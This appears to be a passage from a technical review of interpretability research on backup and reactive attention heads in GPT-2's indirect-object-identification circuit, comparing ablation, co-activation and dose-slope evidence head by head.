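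A negative slope alone doesn't show that a head works against the right answer in the intact model, as the reactive toy network illustrates. The head's contribution at a dose of +1 would show whether it does, but Ahmad's table of IOI results lists only the slopes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' single ablations show that six of the eight backups support the right answer in the intact model, L9H0 has almost no effect, and only L11H2 clearly works against it. So L11H2 fits the description of a standing opposition to the right answer, but the backups as a group don't.

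Across the ten reachable heads, the slope was larger for heads whose query weights aligned better with the name movers' output (a rank correlation of 0.82). Alignment with the key and value weights showed no such relationship. Since the query determines where a head attends, this suggests that losing the name movers redirects the later heads' attention. McDougall and colleagues also saw heads attend more to "Mary" after such an ablation. With only ten heads, though, the correlation can't establish the mechanism.

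### What the rankings and completeness scores add

Conditional co-ablation recovers Wang's eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, so a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by single ablation gives 0.603, and the best gradient method that Gong and colleagues tried on the intact model gives 0.665. The choice of replacement value matters little, since mean, resample and random-noise ablation all gave AUCs between 0.96 and 0.98. But only four of Wang's eight backups are in co-ablation's top eight, and the ranking doesn't distinguish parallel heads from reactive ones.

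Plain co-activation does almost as well, at 0.93, without any ablation. Gong's team measured it by how closely the size of each head's output followed that of the name movers across prompts. This is evidence that the backups are already active in the intact model and share a cause with the name movers, but it is weaker than it looks because all eight backups are in the last three layers, where heads tend to score highly on co-activation anyway. Among the heads in those layers alone, co-activation's score falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation still reaches 0.909.

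These tests are somewhat circular, because Wang's labels came from ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model to make a second list, of heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five heads on it are among Wang's eight. The other two are L11H1 and L11H6, and L11H6 is the extra head that follows Ahmad's dose law. Conditional co-ablation recovered this list even better, at 0.983.

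Wang's eight heads are probably not the only ones that compensate. Freezing them caused a drop of 0.57, while freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, but the size of the drop varied widely.

Gong's team also checked whether the heads it found make the circuit more complete. Their score compares how much the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when the name movers are removed, with 0 meaning that the two falls are equal:

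| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.47 |
| Adding eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Adding the eight most co-active heads | 0.40 |
| Wang's documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Adding the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |

The best-scoring set contained only one of the backup heads that Wang's team identified. A set can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response without the other backups, so the improvement from 0.47 to 0.24 doesn't prove that the added heads are the backups.

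The score also covers only one removal. Using a greedy search, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between their circuit and the full model, or 87% of the intact logit difference. The simpler circuit without backup or negative heads did about equally badly. Most of the sets that exposed these gaps mixed heads with different roles, so the model may have redundancy unrelated to the name movers.

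### Head by head

A backup head's layer limits which kind of redundancy it can show, because a head can respond only to ablations in earlier layers. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 and one layer before the third, L10H0, so they can't respond to an ablation of any of them. If these two heads are redundant with the name movers, the redundancy must be parallel. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to an ablation of L9H6 or L9H9 but not of L10H0, and the two in layer 11 can respond to an ablation of any of the three.

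For the rest, the most useful numbers are Vaidyanathan and colleagues' losses from ablating each head and Ahmad and colleagues' slopes:

| Head | Loss from ablating it, name movers intact | Change in that loss once they are ablated | Dose slope | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 | Out of reach | Parallel, if redundant at all |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | +0.028 | Out of reach | Parallel, if redundant at all |
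| L10H1 | 0.110 | +0.017 | −0.004 (near zero) | Probably parallel |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | −0.015 | −0.018 | Probably parallel |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | +0.097 | −0.012 (near zero) | Mixed |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | +0.260 | −0.084 | Reactive or mixed |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | +0.066 | −0.018 | Unresolved |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 | −0.127 | Reactive |

The third column explains how the group can take over while three of its most typical members do not. The changes add up to about 1.06, and L11H2 and L10H2 account for roughly 80% of that. Neither resembles a name mover. (The sum is only a guide, because the backups may interact with one another as well.)

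L10H1 and L10H10 look like weaker name movers. In denoising, L10H10 ranks fourth of all 144 heads and L10H1 sixth, so both write the answer on ordinary prompts. Removing the name movers hardly changes how much either head contributes. On this evidence, their contributions add to those of the name movers, so "backup" is a misleading name for them.

The evidence is weaker for L10H10, whose effect grows by 0.050 when L9H9 alone is ablated but not when all three name movers are. Opposing responses may be cancelling each other out. L10H10 also scores 0.481 in denoising but only 0.113 in noising, so something other than the name movers must be masking much of its effect. To confirm that the two heads are parallel, a researcher would have to record their outputs before and after the ablation and find no change.

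L11H2 is the clearest reactive case. Ablating it helps the model while the name movers are intact and hurts once they are gone. Saturation can't reverse the sign of a head's effect, and only one MLP layer and the final normalisation come after this head, so its output almost certainly changed. Before the name movers were ablated, it was already pushing the prediction towards "John", so it was not dormant.

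L10H6 is mixed because it supports the answer in the intact model and its direct contribution triples after the ablation. Ahmad's near-zero slope for L10H6 doesn't necessarily contradict this. The experiment left the third name mover intact and used prompts with the names swapped, which still contain a repeated name, so it may not have disturbed whatever L10H6 responds to. Running the dose experiment with sentences containing three unrelated names would test this.

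L10H2's ablation effect grows sixfold. Either kind of redundancy could produce this growth, but the head's slope and the result of freezing the group both point towards a reaction. Measuring the loss from freezing L10H2 alone after ablating the name movers would decide between them. Gong and colleagues ran that test on every candidate head but reported only how well the results correlated with their score. The loss for L11H9 is also unreported. Its changes are small enough that the final normalisation might explain them, so its test would also need to hold the normalisation fixed.
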